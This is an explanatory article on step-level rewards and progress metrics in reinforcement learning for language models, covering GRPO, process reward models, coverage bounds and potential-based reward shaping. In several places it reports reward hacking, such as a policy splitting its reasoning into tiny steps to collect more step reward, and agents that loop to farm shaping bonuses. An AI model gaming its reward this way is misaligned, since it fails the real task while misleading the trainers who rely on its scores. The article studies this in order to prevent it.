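# Step-level rewards: when intermediate progress metrics help learning and when they mislead it

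## What are step-level rewards, and what problem do they address?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system acts, receives numerical ratings called rewards, and becomes more likely to act in ways that brought high rewards. It was long used mainly for games and robot control, but is now also a standard late stage in training language models to solve mathematical problems, write programs and operate websites. In the simplest setup, the model completes a whole task and then receives one reward for the final result, called an *outcome reward*. A *step-level reward* is given for an individual step, either before the final result is known or in addition to the outcome reward. Assigning step-level rewards requires some way to tell whether a step helped. A *progress metric* is any rule or model that estimates how far a step has brought the task towards completion.

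A few more terms recur throughout the subject. The system in training is the *policy*, seen as a rule that gives a probability to each possible next step. What counts as a step depends on the task: a line of reasoning in a mathematical solution, or, for an agent that acts in some environment, one action together with its result. One complete attempt at a task, from first step to last, is a *trajectory*, or a *rollout* when the trainer samples it for training or scoring. The *return* of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards counting for less:

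return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward for the first step, r₂ is the reward for the second, and γ is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1. When the discount factor is low, distant rewards add very little to the return. With γ = 0.9, for example, a reward of 1 at the fiftieth step adds only about 0.006.

The *advantage* of a step is how much better it is than the average step the policy would take in the same situation. Suppose that success gives a reward of 1, rewards aren't discounted, and the policy finishes the task in 30% of attempts from its current position. If it finishes in 50% of attempts after opening a certain drawer, opening the drawer has an advantage of 0.2. Training makes steps with a positive advantage more likely and steps with a negative advantage less likely. The trainer can't observe the advantage directly and has to estimate it from rewards.

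### One number for fifty steps

ALFWorld is a benchmark of text-based household tasks in which an agent types commands to move between rooms, open things and pick things up. One task is to put a hot cup in a cabinet. In *Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models*, Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) show an agent that found a cup late, then carried it around without heating it until its fifty steps ran out. The outcome reward for that episode is 0, which does not distinguish the correct step of finding the cup from the mistake of not heating it. Working out which steps of a trajectory caused its success or failure is the problem of *credit assignment*, which Marvin Minsky posed in 1961.

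The problem grows with the length of the trajectory. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, puts a written solution to a hard competition problem at 10,000 to 30,000 tokens (the word fragments a model produces one by one) or more. Agents commonly take between ten and a hundred turns and use several hundred thousand tokens. In a run that long, a single wrong command at the third turn gets the same penalty as the dozens of correct actions that follow it.

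How a training method divides the credit is clearest in GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced and which many later methods modify. The older method PPO trains a second network, the critic, to estimate how well things stand at each point of an attempt. The critic is usually about as large as the policy, and it is hard to make accurate at every token when only the last token receives a score. GRPO does without it. The policy makes a group of attempts at the same task, and the trainer compares their rewards:

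advantage of attempt i = (reward of attempt i − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Every token of attempt i, and therefore every step, receives this same value, with no discount. If two of eight attempts succeed, and success scores 1 and failure 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each step of the two successful attempts then gets +1.73, and each step of the six failures gets −0.58. A useless step in a successful attempt is reinforced along with the useful ones. Some of this error averages out over many groups, because useful steps appear more often in successes than in failures, and according to Zhang the crude rule works reasonably well for single written solutions. It works much less well over long agent episodes, where one attempt mixes many good and bad decisions.

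If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean of 0, so every advantage is 0. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) gives an exact identity for right-or-wrong rewards, in which the update from a group is the contrast between its correct and incorrect attempts, multiplied by the group's standard deviation. When all attempts fail or all succeed, there is nothing to contrast, so the update is zero.

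Such a group can still change the policy, but it teaches the policy nothing about the task. GRPO includes a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model, and as *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) points out, that penalty still acts on a group with identical rewards. The training software that Fan and colleagues used also applies a small penalty for invalid actions, which gives some failed attempts lower rewards than others. Neither penalty rewards progress on the task, such as heating the cup.

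Groups without contrast are common. If the policy solves a task with probability p and makes G independent attempts, the chance that all of them succeed or all of them fail is p^G + (1 − p)^G. For a task it solves one time in twenty, all attempts fail about 66% of the time with groups of eight, and about 4% of the time with the 64 attempts per question that *DeepSeekMath* used. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to the recorded solve rates of about 215,000 math problems and estimated that 44% of groups of eight would lack contrast. Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, counted such groups in a training run on grade-school math. Of 800 groups of four attempts, 54.75% failed throughout and 14.5% succeeded throughout, though this was a single run with very small groups. On agent tasks, the start of training can be even worse. In the first round of training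 by Fan and colleagues, all eight attempts failed in 9 of 16 groups on ALFWorld and in 14 of 16 on WebShop, a simulated shopping site, though their policy was a small 1.5-billion-parameter model that could hardly do either task beforehand.

Outcome rewards alone can also reduce this waste. Nie and colleagues dropped the comparison within the group and gave every correct attempt +1 and every wrong one −1. With groups of four, this raised accuracy on the test problems from 28.4% to 73.8%. Doubling the group size while keeping the comparison raised it to 81.7%, and the two changes together raised it to 85.8%. Both changes recover a signal from groups that had none, but neither shows which steps of an attempt helped or hurt, which is the purpose of a step-level reward. The −1 still falls on every step of a failed attempt, including finding the cup.

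### Where step scores come from

The simplest progress metric is a handwritten rule, such as a reward for entering a new room or a penalty for an invalid command. These rules take almost no compute to run, and anyone can inspect them. But Fan and colleagues argue that they capture the form of a good step and miss whether the step serves the task.

People can also judge the steps. For PRM800K, the best-known collection of these judgements, human labellers checked solutions to maths problems step by step. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) rates human labels as the most faithful source and the hardest to scale.

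Step rewards can also be estimated by sampling, without human labellers. The trainer cuts a solution off after a given step, lets a model complete it K times, and counts how many completions end in the right answer. If six of eight do, the step gets 0.75. *FunPRM* (2026), which deals with code generation, describes this fraction as the usual estimate of a partial solution's worth. According to Zhang, Math-Shepherd, an early system of this kind, labelled a step correct if enough completions succeeded. The method needs only a way to check final answers, but it takes a great many completions, and the result depends on the model that writes them. The fraction estimates a step's chance of leading to the right answer, whereas a human checker judges whether the step itself is correct. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, call these *value*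 and *correctness* labels, and note that a logically correct step need not have a high chance of leading to the right answer.

Human labels and sampled completions are both used mostly to train another model, called a *process reward model* (PRM). A PRM takes a problem, the steps so far and the newest step, and returns a score for that newest step. An outcome reward model scores only complete solutions. Once trained on the labels, a PRM can score new solutions without a human labeller or further sampling. Some PRMs output only a score, while others write a critique first and base the score on it. Errors in the labels carry over to the PRM, which also makes its own, particularly on problems unlike those it was trained on. Liu and colleagues report that many process and outcome reward models do worse when the subject, difficulty or format of the reasoning changes.

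The last source is a general-purpose model that has seen no step labels for the task and is asked a question about each step. Usually this is a large language model acting as a judge, which is slow and expensive over long episodes and replies in text that a program then has to parse. Fan and colleagues instead used a model that answers yes/no questions with probabilities. They gave it the log of an episode and asked, for each step, whether it had made progress toward completing the task. They still classify the result as a process reward model (PRM), though they trained nothing for the purpose, so a method called a PRM may not include a model trained on step labels. The log also ends with a line stating whether the episode succeeded, so the scores divide a known outcome among the steps and are not an independent assessment of it.

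### Choosing a solution and training a policy

A step score has two different uses, and evidence about one is often mistaken for evidence about the other. The first is selection, which leaves the policy unchanged. A trained policy produces, say, sixteen solutions to a problem, a PRM scores their steps, and the program returns the solution with the highest average score. The PRM can also score unfinished solutions, so that a search extends the promising ones and abandons the rest.

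The second job is to serve as a reward in training, where the score changes the policy. *DeepSeekMath* includes a version of GRPO that does this, so only the outcome version of GRPO gives every step equal credit. In the step-level version, a PRM scores each step of each attempt, the trainer standardises the scores across the group, and a token's advantage is the sum of the standardised scores from its own step to the end. Fan and colleagues instead keep the outcome advantage and add to each step a standardised score for that step alone. An early step's advantage therefore includes the scores of later steps in *DeepSeekMath*'s method but not in theirs.

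Liu and colleagues conclude from existing comparisons that PRMs often beat outcome reward models at selection and search, provided that reliable step scores are available. They find the advantage less clear in reinforcement learning, where outcome-level rewards can work better and PRMs may suffer from severe *reward hacking*, in which a policy scores high on its reward while failing at the task the reward was meant to represent. This difference is to be expected, because a scorer's mistake does harm during selection only if the policy happens to produce a solution that the scorer overrates, and the harm is limited to one bad answer. During training, the same mistake makes the policy more likely to produce the overrated step with each round.

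### A map with five places

A small task shows how a sensible-looking progress metric can go wrong. An agent starts at S and has to reach the goal G. There are three places between them, A, B and C, and only six moves exist. Reaching G gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and the discount factor is 0.9. The designer knows the route from S through A to G and regards A as the halfway point, so they add a reward of 0.5 every time the agent enters A.

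| Move | Outcome reward | Step-level reward |
|---|---|---|
| S to A | 0 | 0.5 |
| S to C | 0 | 0 |
| A to G | 1 | 0 |
| C to G | 1 | 0 |
| A to B | 0 | 0 |
| B to A | 0 | 0.5 |

Although A is closer to the goal than S, rewarding the agent for entering A can cause a problem because the agent receives 0.5 every time it enters. It can go to B, return to A for another 0.5, and repeat this until the episode ends. The trip through B is a *detour*, meaning steps that raise the step-level reward without making success more likely or nearer. Whether the loop yields more total discounted reward than walking on to G depends on the discount factor and the size of the reward for entering A.

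The other fault is that the metric gives no reward along the route through C, because the designer did not think of it. That route is exactly as short as the route through A and ends at the same goal, so the outcome reward does not favor either. An agent that trains on the sum of the two rewards will nevertheless learn to avoid C.

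## When does feedback at every step speed up learning?

On the five-place map, a policy that moves at random reaches G within two moves in three out of four attempts. It receives the outcome reward often enough to learn the route, so a step-level reward could speed up learning only slightly. The case for step rewards comes from tasks where an untrained policy almost never succeeds.

### One path among a million

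If a task has H decisions in a row, with two choices at each, and only one sequence of choices reaches the goal, a random attempt succeeds with probability 1/2^H. The first success therefore takes 2^H attempts on average, which is 1,024 for ten decisions, about a million for twenty and about a billion for thirty. If only reaching the goal is rewarded, a method like GRPO has no differences in reward to learn from until that first success.

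Now suppose that a checker identifies the first wrong decision after each failed attempt. With only two choices, the learner then knows the right one. It keeps the earlier decisions, corrects the mistake and tries again. Each decision causes at most one failed attempt, and about half cause none because the learner guesses right. Twenty decisions take 11 attempts on average and 21 at worst.

This learner permanently retains the checker's feedback and always treats it as correct. In *Save the Good Prefix*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result for a learner closer to those in use, which shifts its probabilities a little after every attempt. Their task is a tree with the question at its root. Each reasoning step leads to one of two new positions, and only one path of H steps ends in the correct answer. The policy initially takes either branch with equal probability.

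In both versions of the training, a correct attempt gives a reward of 1 to all its steps. In the step-level version, a failed attempt also gives a smaller reward, α, to the steps before its first error. The theorem compares how many attempts the policy needs, on average, before it answers correctly with probability at least 1 − ε. With η as the learning rate, the bounds are, up to constant factors:

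outcome reward only: at least 2^H / (ηH)

correct opening steps rewarded too: at most (H / (ηα)) · log(H/ε)

The first bound is exponential in the number of steps H, while the second grows only slightly faster than H. In the proof, this difference arises because, with outcome rewards, only a complete success changes the policy. After N successes, the policy makes each correct choice with probability 1/(1 + e^(−ηN)), and a whole attempt succeeds with that probability raised to the power H. For N = 0 this is 1/2^H, and it stays there until the first success. With step rewards, half of the first attempts get the opening step right, and each of them makes that step more likely. Once the policy takes that step almost every time, half of its attempts get the second step right as well, and learning moves down the tree one level at a time.

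The assumptions are strong. The labels are perfect, so the reward stops exactly where an attempt leaves the correct path. There is only one correct path, so the labels can't mark a valid alternative as an error. The policy also starts untrained, unlike a language model pretrained on a great deal of mathematics. A model that made each of twenty choices correctly 90% of the time would finish the task, and receive the outcome reward, in about 12% of attempts.

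### When the final result is enough

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) reaches a seemingly opposite conclusion, that under certain conditions learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from steps, up to factors polynomial in H. Its main result concerns a learner that must find a good policy using only attempts that have already been collected. The data contain either the reward for every step or only the total for each attempt.

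When only totals are recorded, their method uses ordinary least squares to fit a function that assigns a reward to each step, so that the step rewards sum as closely as possible to the totals. It then passes these inferred rewards to any algorithm that expects step rewards.

An agent can learn which steps are good even when it sees only its total reward at the end. Suppose it walks down a corridor with twenty junctions and turns left or right at each, with both turns leading to the same next junction. Some turns give slightly more reward than others. To estimate the value of turning left at the seventh junction, the agent compares the average total of attempts that went left there with the average of those that went right. The other nineteen choices roughly balance out between the two groups. A few hundred random attempts therefore give a fair estimate for every junction, even though they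 cover only a tiny fraction of the about one million possible routes.

The condition behind this is *coverage*. For each step in each situation, divide how often the policy under evaluation takes it by how often it occurs in the data. The largest of these ratios is the coverage coefficient C. In the corridor, random data contain each turn half the time, so C is at most 2 for any policy. The same ratio for complete routes would be 2^20. Jia and colleagues show that the smaller number is the one that matters. If the learner uses n attempts and chooses among M candidate reward functions, one of which is true, its error in estimating a policy's return is, with probability at least 1 − δ and up to a constant factor, at most

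H^(3/2) · √(C · log(M/δ) / n)

The amount of data needed for a given accuracy therefore grows with H³ and with C. It grows exponentially with length only if C does. The simple version of the method guarantees a good final policy only if C is bounded for every policy it might produce. A more cautious version needs coverage of only the best policy.

The proof addresses the possibility that errors in the inferred rewards cancel, with one step too high and another too low, so that the totals still match. It relies on the fact that what follows a given state does not depend on how the agent got there. If the inferred rewards were too high along some routes into a state and correct along others, later rewards that corrected the total for the first routes would introduce an error for the others, so the totals could not match for all of them.

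In the tree, paths never rejoin. Each position contains its whole history, so data that cover the last correct step must contain the entire correct path, and with random data C rises to 2^H. The bound of Jia and colleagues still holds there but requires an exponential amount of data. They note that the saving disappears when a language model's state is the text so far, because the final state then contains the whole trajectory. For such a model, good coverage means that the data already include good solutions reasonably often.

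Even with perfect step labels, a fixed batch of random attempts in the tree would still have to be exponentially large, because only one attempt in 2^h is still correct after h steps. The exponential saving in *Save the Good Prefix* depends on collecting new attempts with the improved policy. Its theorem is about finding good behaviour, so it does not contradict the one by Jia and colleagues, which is about learning from data that already cover such behaviour.

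They also use "step reward" to mean different things. Jia and colleagues compare seeing the total of the task's own rewards with seeing them one by one. When a maths problem is graded only on the final answer, the task's reward for every earlier step is 0, and seeing those zeros teaches the learner nothing. A label marking whether the attempt is still on the correct path adds information missing from the task's rewards.

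In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) extend the comparison to learners that must explore. They show that outcome rewards are almost as good as step rewards if a single mixture of data could cover every policy the learner might try. The number of attempts needed then grows with H³ and with the coverage coefficient of the best such mixture, which is 2 in the corridor and 2^H in the tree. Their general algorithm is also very different from GRPO, because in each round it searches all candidate reward and value functions together for the most optimistic pair that fits the data. They describe this computation as inefficient.

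Outcomes can be uninformative even in short tasks. Chen and colleagues construct a family of two-step tasks whose rewards depend on d unknown parameters. A learner that sees both rewards needs about d²/ε² attempts to come within ε of the best policy, while one that sees only their sum needs a number exponential in d. Jia and colleagues suggest that where step feedback works better in practice, the likely cause is the training algorithm, not a lack of information in the outcomes. GRPO, which gives every step equal credit, fits that explanation, but only for tasks with good coverage.

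### From choosing solutions to training on them

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023), the experiment that made step labels popular, used them to train a reward model rather than a policy. It compared two ways of training a reward model to recognise good solutions to competition problems from the MATH dataset. The model that wrote the solutions, fine-tuned from GPT-4, stayed fixed throughout. The process reward model (PRM) was trained on PRM800K, which contains about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions. Labellers marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, and mostly stopped at the first mistake. The PRM scored a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step was correct. The outcome reward model was trained only on whether the final answers were right.

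The PRM picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 test problems when choosing from 1,860 solutions per problem. Its lead over the outcome model grew with the number of solutions, while the outcome model did only slightly better than majority vote, which takes the most common answer. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions to each, the PRM picked a correct one for 72.9%, the outcome model for 63.8% and majority vote for 61.3%.

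This comparison is uneven because the two reward models had learned from different solutions. Lightman and colleagues therefore repeated it with smaller models trained on identical solutions, using the large PRM in place of human labellers. The models trained on step labels did better at every training set size. They did better even when the whole-solution labels came from the large PRM, which, unlike a check of the final answer, could reject a right answer reached by wrong reasoning. Uesato and colleagues (2022) had earlier found little difference between the two kinds of feedback on grade-school problems, which Lightman and colleagues attribute to that study's much smaller number of step labels.

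"Let's Verify Step by Step" attributes the success of its process reward model (PRM) to easier credit assignment. Feedback at every step did speed up learning, but the model that learned faster was the PRM, which scores solutions. The paper deliberately leaves open whether a policy would learn faster from the PRM's scores.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese developer DeepSeek's report on its first widely known reasoning model, lists process reward models (PRMs) among the project's early failed attempts. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which traces how research projects changed course, recounts two of the reasons: it is hard to define a single step in general reasoning, and hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. The third reason is that a learned PRM "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it to keep up takes more computation and complicates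 training. *DeepSeek-R1* still rates PRMs as good at ranking finished solutions and guiding a search, but DeepSeek found that their benefit in large-scale reinforcement learning was too small to justify the added computation.

DeepSeek then trained R1-Zero, the first version of the model, with GRPO and fixed rules that checked the answer and the format. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), this run used no neural reward models of any kind, and the full R1 added learned preference rewards only late in training, once its reasoning was solid. So DeepSeek's worry about reward hacking applied to learned scorers in general, including those that judge whole answers. R1-Zero's success shows that a capable base model can improve a great deal without step scores, but such a model, unlike the learner in the tree, already solves some of its training problems.

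*Save the Good Prefix*, a later report from Tencent AI Lab and three universities, is more favourable. Besides its theorem, it presents a training method that avoids some of the problems DeepSeek raised. The policy has to number its steps, which settles what a step is. A fixed PRM then scores only the failed attempts, and the trainer uses those scores only to find the first error, which it takes to be the first step scoring below 0.8. In the basic version, every token before that step receives 0.5 and every token from there on receives 0, while all tokens of a correct attempt receive 1. The trainer then subtracts the group's average.

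This produces a signal even when all eight attempts in a group fail, where GRPO has none. If each attempt is correct for its first third, the average is about 0.17, so the opening third gets +0.33 and the rest gets −0.17. If six attempts succeed and only two fail in this way, the average rises to 0.79. The correct opening of a failed attempt then gets −0.29, and the part after the error gets −0.79. Liu, Yu and colleagues found that, for an instruction-tuned model, replacing negative values on correct openings with 0 worked better.

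The basic version also led to reward hacking. The policy could collect more reward by splitting its reasoning into many tiny steps, which moved more text ahead of the first error. The researchers then withheld the reward from the last stretch of text before the error, a stretch as long as the question. The number of steps fell sharply and accuracy improved.

They tested the corrected method on eight mathematics benchmarks with three Qwen3 models. They compared it with GRPO and with two methods that turn step scores into a single reward for the whole attempt. One mixes the average PRM score into the outcome reward, and the other gives a failed attempt more reward when a larger share of its steps is correct. The table shows average accuracy (%) over 16 attempts per question.

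| Model | Before training | GRPO | Average step score mixed in | Share of correct steps | First error only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 20.2 | 33.7 | 31.8 | 32.4 | 35.4 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 16.8 | 36.6 | 35.2 | 35.0 | 38.0 |
| Qwen3-4B (instruction-tuned) | 37.1 | 42.9 | 39.8 | 43.1 | 44.8 |

The gain over GRPO is between 1.4 and 1.9 points, far from an exponential speed-up, and the averages have no error bars. But these models could already solve many of the problems before training, and their solutions had to fit into 4,096 tokens, so the conditions were milder than those of the theorem. On all three models, mixing in the average step score did worse than using no step scores. Evidently a PRM doesn't help by itself, and much depends on how the trainer uses its scores.

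Larger gains appeared on questions that the policy rarely solves. On two years of AIME, an American mathematics competition, the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy with one attempt per question rose only slightly, from 19.1% under GRPO to 20.5%. The share of questions it solved at least once in 128 attempts rose from 53.3% to 59.9%. This share rose by 3.5 points for the smaller base model and by 2.5 points for the instruction-tuned one. With only 8 or 16 attempts, however, the instruction-tuned model did slightly worse than it did under GRPO.

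Failed attempts contain material to learn from. According to the PRM, 88% of a sample of 3,000 failed attempts had at least one correct step before the first error, and on average the first 34% of the steps were correct. Liu, Yu and colleagues also restarted the policy from such correct openings on the 30 AIME problems of 2025. At least one restart reached the answer for eight problems that the policy had failed in all 32 full attempts, while one problem was solved in a full attempt but in no restart. This comparison favors the restarts, because a problem could get up to 1,024 of them (32 from each of up to 32 openings), compared with 32 full attempts.

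### Long tasks, rare success and accurate scores

Task length matters mainly because it makes success rare. Zhang cites a setup for SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software repairs, in which agents averaged about 64 turns. If every turn had to be right and the policy got each one right 90% of the time, it would succeed about once in 850 attempts, and 99% of groups of eight attempts would contain no successes. Real agents do better than this because they can often notice a bad turn and undo it. If the policy already completes a long task half the time, there are plenty of successes and failures to compare, though credit is still spread evenly over good and bad steps. The policy's current success rate is therefore a better guide than the number of steps to whether step-level feedback will help, and measuring it takes only a batch of attempts.

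When success is rare, most of the training signal comes from step scores, so their errors matter most in the tasks that need them. Some errors are much worse than others. Liu, Yu and colleagues tested their process reward model (PRM) on 1,700 wrong solutions in which people had marked the first mistake. The PRM flagged the correct step in 63.2% of cases, an earlier step in 25.0%, a later one in 7.3%, and no step in 4.5%. Flagging too early only withholds reward from some correct steps, which outcome training would have penalised anyway. If the PRM flags no step, the method gives no reward for that attempt. Only flagging too late rewards a wrong step, and the researchers chose the threshold of 0.8 partly to make this rare.

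Scattered mistakes of this kind slow learning without reversing it, as long as the correct step earns the reward more often than the wrong one. But if the scorer in the tree always scores the wrong branch higher at one level, the policy learns to take that branch, and the successes that could correct it become even rarer. When the labels are accurate, the method has less influence as the policy improves, because the PRM scores only failed attempts and the policy produces fewer of them.

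## Which step rewards leave the best behaviour unchanged?

The loop through B on the five-place map has well-known precedents. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal 1,000 metres away. In their first experiments, the agent received a reward for riding towards the goal and no penalty for riding away from it. It rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. A circling bicycle heads towards the goal about half of the time, so each lap earned more reward without bringing the agent any closer to the goal.

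*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) reports a similar case from robot soccer. Possession matters in soccer, so the designers rewarded the robot for touching the ball. It learned to stay next to the ball and touch it as often as possible.

In both cases the agent could repeat the rewarded event without getting any closer to success. A small penalty for every step does not reliably prevent this. In lecture slides on the paper by Ng and colleagues, Klassen (2016) describes a row of places with a goal at the right-hand end. The agent loses 1 point for each step and gains 100 for reaching the goal, and the designer adds 3 for every step to the right. A step right and a step back then earn a total of 3 − 1 − 1 = 1. Without discounting, an agent that moves back and forth for long enough earns more than it could by reaching the goal.

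### Charging for the way back

Researchers call the practice of adding rewards to guide learning *reward shaping*. Ng and colleagues asked which additions are safe in a Markov decision process, a task in which the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and the chosen action. Their answer starts from a *potential*, a number Φ(s) that the designer assigns to each state s. For a move from s to s′, the trainer adds the shaping reward

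F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the task's own reward. The theorem states that every policy that is optimal with this addition is also optimal without it, and the other way round. The designer may choose any potential, including a foolish one.

The proof takes one line of algebra. Along a trajectory that visits the states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + … = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

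Each potential between the first and the last appears twice in the sum, with opposite signs, so these terms cancel. If the final state has potential zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The same holds for a trajectory that never ends if γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. The agent can't influence where it starts, so shaping shifts the return of every trajectory from that start by the same amount and can't change their order.

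The argument also works from a state s in the middle of a task, where shaping lowers every policy's expected return from s onward by exactly Φ(s). Klassen points out that shaping therefore preserves near-optimal policies too. A policy whose return is 0.01 below the best with shaping is also 0.01 below the best without it.

On the five-place map, the designer can still treat A as halfway to the goal by giving it a potential of 0.5 and every other place a potential of 0. Entering A then adds 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 to the reward, and leaving it subtracts 0.5. The table compares these step rewards with the naive metric.

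| Route | Outcome reward only | With 0.5 per entry to A | With potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| S, A, G | 0.9 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| S, C, G | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| S, A, B, A, G | 0.729 | 1.634 | 0.729 |
| S, A, B, A, B, … for ever | 0 | about 2.63 | 0 |

With the naive metric, going straight through A gives 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4. Looping once first gives 0.5 + 0.81 × 0.5 + 0.729 = 1.634, because the agent re-enters A two moves later and reaches the goal on its fourth move. Looping forever gives 0.5 / (1 − 0.81), or about 2.63, so the best policy never reaches the goal.

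With the potential, the direct route gets a reward of 0.45 on entering A and 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 on moving to G, so its return is 0.45 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.9. The single loop's return is 0.45 − 0.45 + 0.3645 + 0.3645 = 0.729. In the endless loop, each entry and the departure after it cancel. Since S has potential zero, all four returns are the same as without shaping. The routes through A and C also tie again, which corrects the naive metric's other fault.

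*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compares two ways of using Φ as a reward in robot control. Direct shaping, the naive metric, gives the agent the current level of Φ at every step, while potential-based shaping gives it the improvement in Φ. An agent can keep collecting reward under direct shaping by staying where Φ is high, but under potential-based shaping it can earn the same improvement again only after losing that reward when Φ falls.

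### What the converse claims

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that the potential form is necessary in the sense that any other addition may yield suboptimal policies "unless further assumptions are made about the underlying MDP" (the Markov decision process). So for every shaping reward without this form, there is some task in which it misleads, though that may not be the task at hand.

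On the map, suppose the bonus for entering A is b and the reward for reaching G is R. An agent at A can take R at once, or loop first and get 0.9b + 0.81R. Looping is better only if b is greater than about 0.211R. With R = 1 and a bonus of 0.2, the best policy for the combined reward therefore goes straight through A. This policy is also optimal for the task, even though the bonus is not potential-based. If the designer keeps the bonus but halves the reward at G, the threshold falls to about 0.106 and looping becomes worthwhile. Raising the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.99 lowers the threshold to about 0.02, even with R = 1. Whether a bonus of 0.2 is safe therefore depends on the task's reward and discount factor.

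The reward for correct opening steps in *Save the Good Prefix* also lacks the potential form, because a failed attempt keeps the credit for its opening steps with no later deduction. Liu, Yu and colleagues analyse a tree with a single correct path and perfect labels. Following that path is still the best behaviour there, because a correct attempt gets more reward at every step than a failed one can. The single correct path and perfect labels are further assumptions of the kind Ng and colleagues had in mind.

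*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the 1999 result by describing all the reward changes that preserve a given task's optimal policies. This set includes more than potential-based rewards, but it differs from task to task. A designer would have to know which actions are optimal to check whether a reward belongs to the set, and would then have little need for a progress metric.

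### Endings, discounts and clipping

Potential-based shaping doesn't require knowing the best route, but it does depend on how the trainer ends episodes and adds up rewards. In the proof, the term γ^T Φ(s_T) remained at the end of a trajectory, and it vanishes only if the final state has potential zero. If that potential is positive, it acts as an extra reward for ending in that state. This matters for any agent that can stop before completing the task, for example by submitting an unfinished answer.

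A time limit causes the same problem. If the trainer cuts an episode off at A after one move, the agent keeps the 0.45 for entering and never loses the 0.5 for leaving. With a limit of three moves, the route S, A, B, A keeps 0.729 × 0.5 = 0.3645 without reaching G. This is less than the 0.9 for reaching G, so the best route is unchanged. But if A had a potential above about 1.23, being at A when time ran out would earn more than reaching G. A designer who uses percentage completed as the potential, with values up to 100, would easily exceed this. Setting the potential of the last state to zero, however the episode ends, fixes the problem because the last move then cancels any remaining credit.

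The shaping reward also has to use the same discount factor as the return. If a designer adds the plain difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s) on the map but still discounts the return at 0.9, the route through A gives 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.95 and the route through C gives 0.9. The agent again learns to avoid C.

Clipping, which replaces negative shaping rewards with zero, is more dangerous. A trainer may do this to reward progress without punishing setbacks, but it removes the penalty for leaving A and keeps the reward of 0.45 for entering it. That reward is well above the threshold of 0.211, so looping forever is again the best policy. Randløv and Alstrøm's first reward function had the same fault, since it rewarded moving towards the goal but did not penalise moving away.

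In methods that compare attempts within a group, the effect of potential-based rewards depends on how the trainer credits each step. If the trainer adds undiscounted potential-based rewards to the total of each attempt and then applies GRPO's outcome rule, nothing changes. Every attempt in the group starts from the same question, so every total shifts by the same −Φ(s₀), and subtracting the group's mean removes it. If the trainer instead credits each step only with its own score, as Fan and colleagues do, the penalty for leaving A never reaches the step that entered it. Moving from S to A gets 0.45 and moving from S to C gets 0, although the two routes are equally good. The cancellation requires each step to receive the sum of the rewards that follow it. Subtracting an average from every step's score also disturbs this sum, because it shifts the total by an amount that depends on the number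 of steps. The Delta correction for process reward models and the net-progress reward for visual agents rely on a similar cancellation.

Finally, the potential has to stay fixed. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) restricts the classical guarantee to potentials that do not vary with time, and warns that replay buffers, learned critics and reward normalisation may break its conditions in modern training. A replay buffer stores old steps for reuse. If the trainer has revised the potential since those steps were stored, the buffer may contain a step into A with a credit of 0.45 and a step out of A with a charge of only 0.2.

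### What a potential does during learning

If shaping leaves the ranking of all policies unchanged, it can help only by changing how a learner reaches the best one, and how much it helps depends on the learner.

For each step, a policy-gradient method finds the direction in which to move the policy's parameters to make that step more likely, then multiplies it by the return that followed. Potential-based shaping lowers the return from state s onward by Φ(s), whichever step the policy takes there. An amount subtracted from the return regardless of the step taken is called a *baseline*. The probabilities of the steps at s sum to 1, so raising some lowers others, and the directions average to zero when weighted by those probabilities. Subtracting a baseline therefore leaves the expected update unchanged and affects only how much individual updates vary around it.

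Suppose that an agent at A goes straight to G half of the time and otherwise makes one loop first, and that one adjustable number controls this choice. The return from A is 1 for the direct move and 0.81 for the loop. Because the odds are even, each update changes the number by half the return times the learning rate, raising it after a direct move and lowering it after a loop.

| Potential of A | Update after going straight to G | Update after looping first | Average update |
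|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no shaping) | +0.5 | −0.405 | +0.0475 |
| 0.5 | +0.25 | −0.155 | +0.0475 |
| 0.905 | +0.0475 | +0.0475 | +0.0475 |
| −5 | +3 | −2.905 | +0.0475 |

The average is the same in every row. A single attempt gives the correct update when the potential is 0.905, the policy's average return from A. When the potential is −5, the two updates are large and nearly cancel, so it takes many more attempts to determine that going straight to G is better.

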